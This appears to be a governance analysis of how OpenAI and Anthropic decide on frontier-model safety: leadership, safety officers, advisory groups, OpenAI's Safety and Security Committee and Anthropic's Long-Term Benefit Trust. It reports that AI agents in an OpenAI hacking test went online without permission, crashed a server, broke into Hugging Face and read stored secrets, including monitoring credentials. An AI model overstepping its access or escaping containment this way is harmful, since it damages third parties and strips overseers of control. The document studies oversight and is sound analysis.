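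OpenAI also wants the senior leader responsible for a training run to answer for its safety case in performance reviews. This gives the leader a personal reason to care if a danger is missed, which the threat of lawsuits may not. Under the guidelines, training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alarm in time, so in that one situation someone has to decide to continue. OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them.

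OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, extended the idea beyond training. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release to outsiders. A model must pass a review of its abilities and safeguards before it moves to the next stage. The review before staff use is an important addition because staff use can give the model access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage and the board committee oversees them, 日本時事新聞 reports. This does not establish who signs a stage review. The three vetoes apply to the safety cases for training runs, and under the Preparedness Framework the chief executive or a delegate still gives final approval for a release.

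### How good a judge leadership is

The best argument for leaving the decision with leadership is that the company sees the evidence first. OpenAI had Astra's test results within days and acted on them overnight. An outside body would have needed access to the model, people who could judge a browser attack, and time. But a company can still miss evidence that it is well placed to find. The model that broke into Hugging Face was running without the monitoring that might have caught it. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

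Company leaders can carry out their own decisions. They can stop a training run, reassign engineers and devote a large share of the company's computing power to monitoring. OpenAI has built a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A regulator might need weeks of legal action to get the same result, and would depend on the company's staff to carry it out.

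But company leaders also have a financial reason to avoid delays. OpenAI is short of computing power, and monitoring uses some of what it could sell to customers. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that eight days after Astra's release, demand was so high that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Each week of delay to such a model costs a great deal, and the people who order the delay are responsible for the company's revenue.

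OpenAI accepted delays in August and September, which suggests that a company will sometimes stop itself. But both delays were short, and each followed an incident or a test result that was hard to explain away. They are weaker evidence about a case like Heron's, where the experts disagree and a full answer might take a year. The chief executive would then be weighing lost sales, which are certain, against a danger that may not exist, and could choose release without ignoring any clear warning.

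Company leaders have themselves asked for limits on this freedom. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival developers, though Siddiqui thought agreement would be hard to reach. OpenAI has also called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. If a rule bound every developer, companies could no longer use the excuse that being careful would just lose them customers to less careful competitors.

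## When internal safety officers and advisory groups decide or advise

A chief executive who judges a model's dangers relies on employees to run the tests and explain the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have given some of these employees a formal role. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the decision with the chief executive, while OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation that the chief executive can reject.

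### A second signature or a recommendation

The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and on the April 2025 framework of OpenAI.

| | Responsible Scaling Officer (Anthropic) | Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The policy leaves this open | The company's leadership picks the members, for one-year terms, and the chair |
| Power over a release | Must approve it along with the chief executive | Recommends; leadership can decide without the group |
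| Other powers | Interprets the policy, reviews major contracts, proposes policy changes with the chief executive | Decides in unclear cases whether the framework covers a model; approves the accounts of how harm could come about; can ask for deeper tests |
| Reports to | The policy names no superior; the officer and chief executive send their decisions to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Leadership; the board can reverse the outcome |
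| Where staff report breaches | To the officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer, anonymously if they wish | To the company, under its Raising Concerns Policy |

Since Anthropic needs both signatures, either person can presumably block a decision, though the policy has no procedure for a disagreement. The officer's veto is weaker if the chief executive can easily replace the officer, and the policy sets no fixed term and no bar to removal. Anthropic has given the job to its co-founders. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took it over from Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. A co-founder is hard to push aside and can risk losing the post. But a co-founder also has a large personal stake in the company's success, and Kaplan later publicly defended removing Anthropic's pledge to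 pause.

The officer also helps to write the rules, interprets them, approves decisions under them and hears complaints that someone has broken them. Fama and Jensen would want different people to do some of this. Anthropic has dealt with the most obvious conflict by requiring that any complaint about the officer go to at least one board member. The board also gets quarterly updates on all such reports, whether or not they proved justified. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. In March 2026 it published a revised reporting policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

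OpenAI's advisers have less security. They review the plans of the people who appointed them, and they need the same people's approval to stay on after a year. The chair, also an appointee, makes the group's final decision when one is needed. OpenAI also states that the group cannot "filibuster". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, advises readers to assume that the company will do whatever its leaders want, and doubts that an objection from the group or even the board would succeed. Outsiders have no good way to check this prediction. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major release, but not the group's recommendation, so a failed objection could stay inside the company.

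The group does make the final decision on whether the framework covers a doubtful case. This matters because a model outside the framework needs neither a capabilities report nor a safeguards report.

The group's position has little legal protection, however. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, compared the framework with the separate document that OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European law. OpenAI can be penalized in California for violating the legal document, but that document does not include the group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework is still the foundation of its approach, but the company could probably weaken the group without violating the document that California enforces.

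### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 employees

In February 2026, Anthropic had to apply its two-signature system to a hard case, deciding whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If Opus 4.6 had crossed it, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" describing the main risks from a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend, and what the company had done about them.

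The procedure put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to call a model safe. According to a discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff had to write a report arguing that the threshold was "sufficiently far away". The report then went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. According to the system card, the testing document released with the model, Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the automated tests, so they could no longer help rule out that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. None of them believed that three months of work on the tools around the model could enable it to replace an entry-level researcher.

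It is reasonable to ask for staff opinion here, because these people used the model for research and could notice weaknesses that a test with fixed answers would miss, such as losing track of a project after several days. But 16 people is a small sample. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers had thought the replacement possible, a random sample of 16 would still have included none of them about 19% of the time (0.9^16). The respondents also worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and a "yes" would have made work for their colleagues. A survey of this kind can support the view that a model is probably below the threshold, but it is weak evidence that the threshold is far away.

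Anthropic conceded much of this. It wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 the previous November, it had promised such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The report covered much of what an affirmative case would cover, so Anthropic did a good part of what crossing the threshold would have required, even though it declared that the model had not crossed it.

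Nine months earlier, Anthropic had faced a similar doubt about Claude Opus 4 and decided the other way, activating its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections as a precaution. These protections include rewards for outsiders who find ways past the filters. The same version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was in force on both occasions, and the holders of the same two posts had the authority to decide.

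The company's readiness may explain part of the difference. By May 2025 Anthropic had spent months building the ASL-3 protections, which made caution easier. It had also made the security standard easier to meet. On 14 May, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, it amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill and access to steal a model. Previously the standard had excluded only insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. It may have been, but the timing invites the suspicion that Anthropic could not have met the old standard.

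In February 2026, caution would also have required little immediate extra work, since Anthropic was writing most of the risk analysis anyway. But declaring that a model could do a junior researcher's job would have been a much bigger public step and might have led to calls for a pause. Nothing published shows whether this influenced the decision. The threshold question lapsed on 24 February, when Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The current threshold for automated research is much harder to reach, and a model that could replace only one junior researcher would fall well short of it.

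The second signature could do little to improve this decision because the officer and the chief executive were judging the same 16 answers and the same exhausted tests. Another approver catches mistakes if that person knows something different or would demand stronger evidence, but the policy requires neither.

### The Hugging Face incident

Some of the most important judgments about a model never reach a safety officer or an advisory group. On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity. The staff on call traced it to AI agents in a test of hacking ability and decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Not For Private Gain quotes the responders as advising that stopping the evaluation "was not required".

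A month earlier, another team had noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the hacking tests three days later. In the following days the agents broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including the credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face reported the attack publicly.

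The responders on 27 June had some of the best available evidence about what the models could do, and they exercised one of the most important decision rights, choosing whether to continue or stop. They were not making a threshold determination, and probably nobody would have described their choice as one. Under OpenAI's framework, the advisory group reviews a report before a release, but this choice came during testing, when there was no such report. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the board's safety committee knew of the earlier failures.

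It is also unclear why the responders thought the test could continue. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the company's technical report, complains that the report contains none of the employees' reasoning. The responders may have had good reason. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, so an alarm is less surprising there than elsewhere.

The cut-off rule gives a way to judge such a choice. Suppose that stopping the test for no reason would have cost $50,000 in wasted computing and staff time, and that letting a real break-out continue would have cost $20 million. (Both figures are invented.) The responders should then have stopped the test if the chance of a real break-out was above

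50,000 / (50,000 + 20,000,000) ≈ 0.25%,

or 1 in 400. With stakes like these, the responders could have been right that the alarm was probably harmless and still wrong to let the test run. But someone on call may not know what a break-out would cost. The cost of a needless stop is easier to see, because researchers who have lost a day's work will complain.

OpenAI has since admitted that it handled the warnings badly. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, that they "should" have. The company is drawing up clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Its monitors now page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, the person paged should pause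 the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The 30-minute rule applies the logic of a precautionary designation to a much smaller decision. Its effect depends on which alerts count as severe. The rule would not have applied to the June alert if that alert had arrived with a lower grade.

### Who puts the evidence together

Before the break-in, the evidence was spread across OpenAI. The team that noticed the agents in May, the responders in June and the engineers who repaired the server in July could each see their own part as a minor problem. A team responsible for catastrophic risk as a whole might have connected the parts.

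OpenAI had such a team, called Preparedness. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the company was looking for someone to lead the technical work under its safety framework. Accounts differ on what happened to the team next. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the break-in, and gave its work to senior staff in existing teams. Different people were now responsible for biological risk and hacking, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

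OpenAI replied the next day that it had not disbanded the team. A spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin added this response to the article and admitted there that the outlet should have asked for comment before publishing. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

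In both accounts, separate people are in charge of separate dangers, but the accounts differ on whether the people doing this work still form a team. Specialists who sit with the researchers building the models may hear about problems sooner. But someone still has to notice when a minor security incident is also evidence about a model's abilities, and under the arrangement OpenAI describes, that would be Jain.

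### Three dismissals

OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported both sides' versions. The company said that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

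The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both versions could be partly true. A researcher who briefs outside testers has to share sensitive information, and can share too much of it. But the employer decides what may be shared, investigates suspected breaches and sets the penalty. Even if OpenAI was right on all three counts, colleagues who don't know the details may conclude that speaking frankly with outsiders is dangerous, and say less. A written promise against retaliation, like Anthropic's, gives them limited reassurance, because a company can punish a breach of confidentiality without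 breaking the promise.

### Closeness and dependence

Internal safety staff usually have better information than anyone else who might make the decision. They know which tests went badly and which results their colleagues distrust, and they can order another test the same afternoon. But they depend on the developer for their salaries, shares and access to the models they study. This dependence may cause harm even if no one gives an improper order, because an employee can decide that a borderline result isn't worth arguing over.

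The launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 is the best-known case of a company overruling its own experts. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold because the rubber seals in the boosters might fail. NASA officials challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then conferred and withdrew it over the engineers' objections. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate NASA, a major customer. It also found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the engineers' opposition.

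The engineers had the right information and gave the right advice, but they could not veto the launch or bypass their managers. An officer with the authority of Anthropic's safety officer could have refused to sign, while an advisory group like OpenAI's could have objected in writing and the leadership could still have launched.

Anthropic has better safeguards than OpenAI against internal objections failing to reach the top. It sends the internal criticism of each Risk Report to the board and the trust, and it shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can tell whether it leaves out their doubts. OpenAI's board committee can demand any report, but it has to know that there is something to ask for.

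## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI consists of two organisations. OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company by appointing its directors. The Safety and Security Committee is a group of the Foundation's directors that can require the company to add safeguards to a model or halt its release. Fortune (2025) reported in November 2025 that the committee had four members. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

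### From advice to a veto

On 17 November 2023, before the committee existed, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to do this, but it explained little, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor that had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. Staff and investors had shown they could undo a decision that was formally the board's alone. The episode is only a rough guide to what would happen if the committee blocked a release, because delaying a model by a few weeks threatens staff and investors far less than losing a chief executive.

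OpenAI created the committee in May 2024. Altman was one of the four directors leading it, and Carrier Management (2024) reported that its job was to make recommendations to the board. That September the board gave the committee more authority, and Altman left it. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for each major release. OpenAI announced that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. One of the committee's first reviews was of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

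The committee's present powers come from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, reviewed the plan, and OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. Both then attached conditions. They appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The main conditions for the committee are these:

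- It belongs to the Foundation and not to the company.
- It can require safeguards, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The company must sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.
- Its chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend all the board's meetings and receives the information that the company's directors receive.
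- The Foundation must tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to its authority.

The second condition lets the committee act without first establishing that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose OpenAI had built Heron and its leaders had judged the 14-point difference in the uplift trial too small to matter. The framework would then require no special safeguards for Heron, but the committee could still demand filters or hold the model back. The conditions do not let the committee order a release that the company's leaders oppose.

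If the company ignored the committee, the Foundation could remove the company's directors, and California could take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first proposal.

These protections depend on a special class of shares that the Foundation holds. Its board may give them up, but it must notify California at least 21 days before agreeing to a change that would materially weaken them. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contract will survive the sale.

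### The duty to consider only the mission

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. On safety and security issues, the company's directors and the committee's members must consider only this mission. According to Delaware's summary, directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

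In terms of the cut-off rule, the duty requires directors to count all the harm from a miss and disregard the profit investors would lose from a false alarm. A director who fulfilled this duty would act on warnings that a company bearing little of the harm would ignore.

But directors can still weigh money as part of the mission. The Foundation held about 26% of the company after the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. If a delayed release lowered the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper, twice the $1 billion minimum it planned to spend in the year from March 2026. A director could sincerely believe that protecting money for medical research serves humanity, or that revenue from today's models pays for safer ones later. The duty rules out releasing a model for openly commercial reasons, but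 outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a director had approved a release because of the money it would bring to the mission.

OpenAI has also not said publicly what counts as a "safety and security" issue. Kolter reads the phrase broadly. In the interview Fortune carried, he included chatbots that harm users' mental health as well as systems that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. These examples show which kinds of harm the committee considers, but not which company decisions need its approval. Releases clearly do. It is less clear whether the company needs approval for a contract with the Pentagon, which Not For Private Gain has asked about, or for a cut in the computing power set aside for monitoring.

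The memorandum defines the approval right partly by "current practice prior to the Recapitalization", which OpenAI has not described in detail. Not For Private Gain has called on OpenAI to publish the relevant contract wording and the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell how far the approval right extends.

The largest uncertainty is whether the committee can stop a training run or an internal test. It oversees safety practices in both development and deployment, but the strongest measure that either state names is halting a release. Neither state mentions training runs or internal tests, though a demand for "mitigation measures" might cover stopping one. This matters because the models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

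The committee's place in OpenAI's release procedure is also unclear. Under the Preparedness Framework, leadership approves a release and the committee oversees the decision. Not For Private Gain found that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the framework to include the committee's power to go beyond the thresholds. A Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), described the committee as having the final say on new models, including Astra. Both descriptions can be right if leadership must approve a release and the committee can still block it. OpenAI's announcements about Astra do not make clear what part the committee played.

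### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused its leaders of abandoning the charity's mission in order to enrich insiders. Kolter testified at the trial in May 2026. In the passage of the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he recalled two occasions on which the committee "sort of formally requested a delay". Many other times, he said, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also held up the model. He said that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

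Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that three other witnesses each suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission: a former safety employee, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and an expert on nonprofit governance. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he planned to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The case was about the charity's mission and its insiders' gains, so the verdict is not a judgment on the committee.

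Kolter's testimony shows that the committee does more than receive briefings. It is hard to conclude much more, because his account, as quoted, does not identify the models or give the dates, reasons or length of either delay. The requests could have come before or after the restructuring, and they might have concerned a capability threshold, a weak safeguard or a missing document. It is also unclear whether the company changed the models while it waited, or how many releases the committee let through without a request.

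The lack of pushback may mean that the company's leaders accept the committee's authority, which would be a good sign, or that the committee has asked only for delays that mattered little to the company. Kolter described the committee as requesting delays rather than ordering them. There is no public evidence that it has faced the harder test of seeking a delay that leadership opposed while a rival was about to release a competing model.

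The informal delays may have done more good than the formal ones, because they improved the evidence before anyone decided. But they can also leave the company unsure what its reviewers will ask for, because the committee has published no standard of its own for when the evidence is enough. Such a standard would be the kind of advance commitment that helps both sides in Henry and Ottaviani's model. Without one, a company may run extra tests to be safe, or it may run only the usual ones and wait to see whether the committee wants more.

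### Staff, time and divided loyalties

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed how well OpenAI had kept its promises to the two states. Some of the assessment's criticisms rest on documents or public facts. Others rest on a lack of public evidence, and OpenAI could answer those by publishing what it knows.

| Subject | OpenAI's account or commitment | Not For Private Gain's criticism | Basis of the criticism |
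|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Leaders brief the committee, which also receives regular technical reports | The committee appears to have no staff of its own | No public evidence of any |
| Hugging Face | The committee oversees the investigation | It may not have known about the earlier containment failures | No public evidence either way |
| Approval contract | The company agreed to sign one | OpenAI has not shown that the contract is in place | No public evidence either way |
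| Independence | Most of the company's directors must be independent | Six of the Foundation's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market | Public information about their companies and investments |

The committee's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found nobody whose job was to help them oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired people to give out grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", though he was answering a question about research staff. A committee can review safety tests without running a laboratory, but someone still has to read the results closely enough to notice what is missing.

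With Astra, for example, part-time directors had less than four weeks to assess the model's abilities and its new safeguards between OpenAI's first warning and the release. Without experts of their own, they would have depended largely on the account of the people who wanted to release it.

If the committee lacks staff, the Foundation can borrow some from the company. The memorandum requires the company to lend the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. Borrowed employees would know the models well, but they would still depend on the company for their pay and careers.

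The chair's right to information is also limited to what the company's board receives, so it would not have given the chair access to the early warnings of the Hugging Face break-in unless staff had passed them to that board.

The two boards consist largely of the same people. When Not For Private Gain wrote its assessment, all of the Foundation's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. These directors see the company's plans and finances at first hand. But the overlap weakens the Foundation's ultimate sanction, because to remove the company's directors for defying the committee, most of the Foundation's directors would have to vote themselves off the company's board.

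Directors who sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company must ignore investors' interests when an issue concerns safety, but may consider them on other issues. OpenAI promised these directors annual training on their duties to each organisation, which the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide. When Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) appeared, OpenAI had not answered a reporter's request for details of how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

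In July 2026, OpenAI appointed two more directors to both boards: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY. OpenAI features both banks as customers on its website. Not For Private Gain warns of a conflict of interest. The risk seems modest, because a bank also has much to lose if criminals get a better hacking tool, and OpenAI did not say that either director would join the committee.

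Adam D'Angelo, who helped lead the committee when it began, is in a more awkward position. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, D'Angelo also owns a stake in Cerebras, a chip company with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract. A supplier of computing power gains when OpenAI trains and sells more models. Under the mission-only duty, D'Angelo may not consider that gain, but nobody is required to sell such a stake.

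### What changed after September 2026

The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to have a second director, besides Kolter, who served on its board but not the company's. Not For Private Gain had complained that the Foundation had not yet named one. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the committee. California's condition refers to a "current" director, which might have meant that an existing member would leave the company's board. Delaware's condition requires only that two of the Foundation's directors not serve on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement, though not its intent.

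Few company directors have Christiano's expertise. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Christiano led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and has tested frontier models for the US government at CAISI. Christiano keeps the government post but will take no part there in OpenAI matters or any model evaluations. Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

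In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices. A member who has said this publicly will find it harder to quietly approve a weak safety case, and could badly damage OpenAI's reputation by resigning.

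The appointment only slightly changes the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both. If none of the committee's other members has left, it now has five members, three of whom are also directors of the company. If the committee decides by majority, those three could outvote Kolter and Christiano.

By mid-November, California's attorney general had sued OpenAI and the Foundation over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state sued under unfair business practices and public nuisance laws, and a court has yet to rule on the allegations.

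If the lawsuit's figure of 80 is right, the committee either knew of many such failures or was not getting information central to its work. The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Under the memorandum, the same office is supposed to notice when the Foundation's oversight fails, and OpenAI is to give it timely information at regular meetings. If the office struggles to get facts by subpoena, it may not learn much from those meetings.

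OpenAI also promised California that it would report publicly, at least once a year, on progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain asked that the first report explain when the committee had delayed models, what resources it had, and how it learned of safety incidents. The restructuring's first anniversary passed in late October 2026, and OpenAI appears not to have published a report by early December. The memorandum sets no calendar date for the first report, so OpenAI may dispute that it is late.

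## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outsiders, currently four, who own no part of the company but elect most of its board. The trustees usually have to work through the directors they elect, who can instruct or replace the chief executive, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release itself.

### How the Trust gets its seats

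Like OpenAI's for-profit company, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. The Trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors through a special class of shares, Class T, described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). These shares carry the power to elect and remove directors but no right to profit. Anthropic phased in this power over time and as it raised money.

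In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026) counted four Trust seats on the seven-seat board in early October 2026. The trustees had filled three of them, with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The fourth had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, one of the shareholders' three, could break a tie, so the Trust's directors did not have a voting majority.

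### The trustees

Neil Buddy Shah, whose background is in global health, chairs the Trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the newest member, Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and later won a Nobel Prize in economics. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and each serves a one-year term. Anthropic pays them for their time, but they get no share of its profits.

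A trustee therefore loses no money when a release is late, and has no financial reason to discount harm to strangers. The directors whom the trustees elect, however, must balance investors' financial interests against the mission and the interests of people the company affects, whereas OpenAI's directors must not consider investors' returns in safety decisions. A Trust-elected director who approves a model of doubtful safety partly because a delay would be expensive may be acting properly.

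Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, thought this gave the company wide leeway to decide whether it was benefiting society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expected the real test to come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly.

### What the listing documents add

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for investors in the sale, states that the Trust would generally have the power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The Trust has no vote on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on those matters through a single special share.

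Outside investors who wanted faster releases could not outvote the Trust or the founders. But the Trust has less protection against the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave, and that together with the employees they can overrule the Trust. Employees get their own class of shares, which votes only on limited matters. Before the listing, loops found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the Trust, but the agreement that governs the Trust was not public and might have contained such a rule.

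At OpenAI in November 2023, staff and investors reversed the board's dismissal of Sam Altman without formal power to do so. Anthropic's founders and staff would have a legal way to overrule the trustees. Some employees, who know the models well, would surely back the trustees in a dispute over safety, but a long delay could cost employees a great deal of money.

The Trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. Anthropic therefore does not need an independent committee to nominate directors, and it has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The board's safety and risk committee looks more independent, since its two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, both hold Trust seats.

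### Informed, consulted or asked to approve

The Trust also has a direct role in decisions about risk, under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

| The Trust's role | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Anthropic informs it | Approved Risk Reports, with the staff's criticism of them; regular briefings on training, test results, safeguards and risk |
| The board consults it | Changes to the policy |
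| It must approve | Risk Reports that lean heavily on marginal risk; the choice of external reviewers |
| It can demand | An external review of all or part of a Risk Report |

For most Risk Reports, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide first, and Anthropic then only informs the Trust. The trustees may object, but they would be asking the two executives to reverse their decision.

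Since 2023, Anthropic has had to consult the Trust before changing the policy, but the board can reject the trustees' advice. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause, presumably after consulting the trustees. Neither the company nor the Trust has published what the trustees advised.

The trustees can refuse only when their approval is required. Even this requirement is part of a voluntary policy, which the board could amend after consulting the trustees. The trustees could respond by replacing the directors they had elected.

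### When a Risk Report needs the Trust's approval

Marginal risk is the risk that a company's model adds to that already posed by rivals' models. OpenAI's framework uses the same idea to justify relaxing safeguards that a rival lacks.

If Anthropic judges that models like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead "partly" by marginal risk, its report must compare rivals' models and safeguards with its own, explain how the comparison affected the assessment, and set out the benefits of continuing. The report must also list what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision. GovAI's summary of the February 2026 version described approval as required even for partial reliance on marginal risk, but under the current wording partial reliance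 requires only the extra analysis.

Suppose the company that built Heron follows the same policy, and its leaders will accept at most 0.001 expected additional weapons attacks a year. (Anthropic's policy contains no such figure.) As before, Heron raises each attacker's chance of success by 2 in 100,000, and its filters stop nine attempts in ten.

If the Risk Report estimates that 200 people a year would try, the expected number of additional attacks is 0.0004. The report does not need to mention rivals. The two executives approve the report, and the trustees hear about it afterwards.

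If the estimate is 450 people, the figure is 0.0009, still under the limit. The report adds that a rival sells a similar model without filters, so Heron's real effect is probably smaller. The decision relies at most partly on this comparison, because the leaders would make the same decision without it. They may owe readers the extra analysis, but they don't need the Trust's approval.

If the estimate is 1,000 people, the figure is 0.002, twice the limit. The leaders still want to go ahead, because they believe that 900 of the 1,000 could get the same help from the rival. Counting only the other 100, Heron adds

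100 × 2/100,000 × 0.1 = 0.0002 attacks per year.

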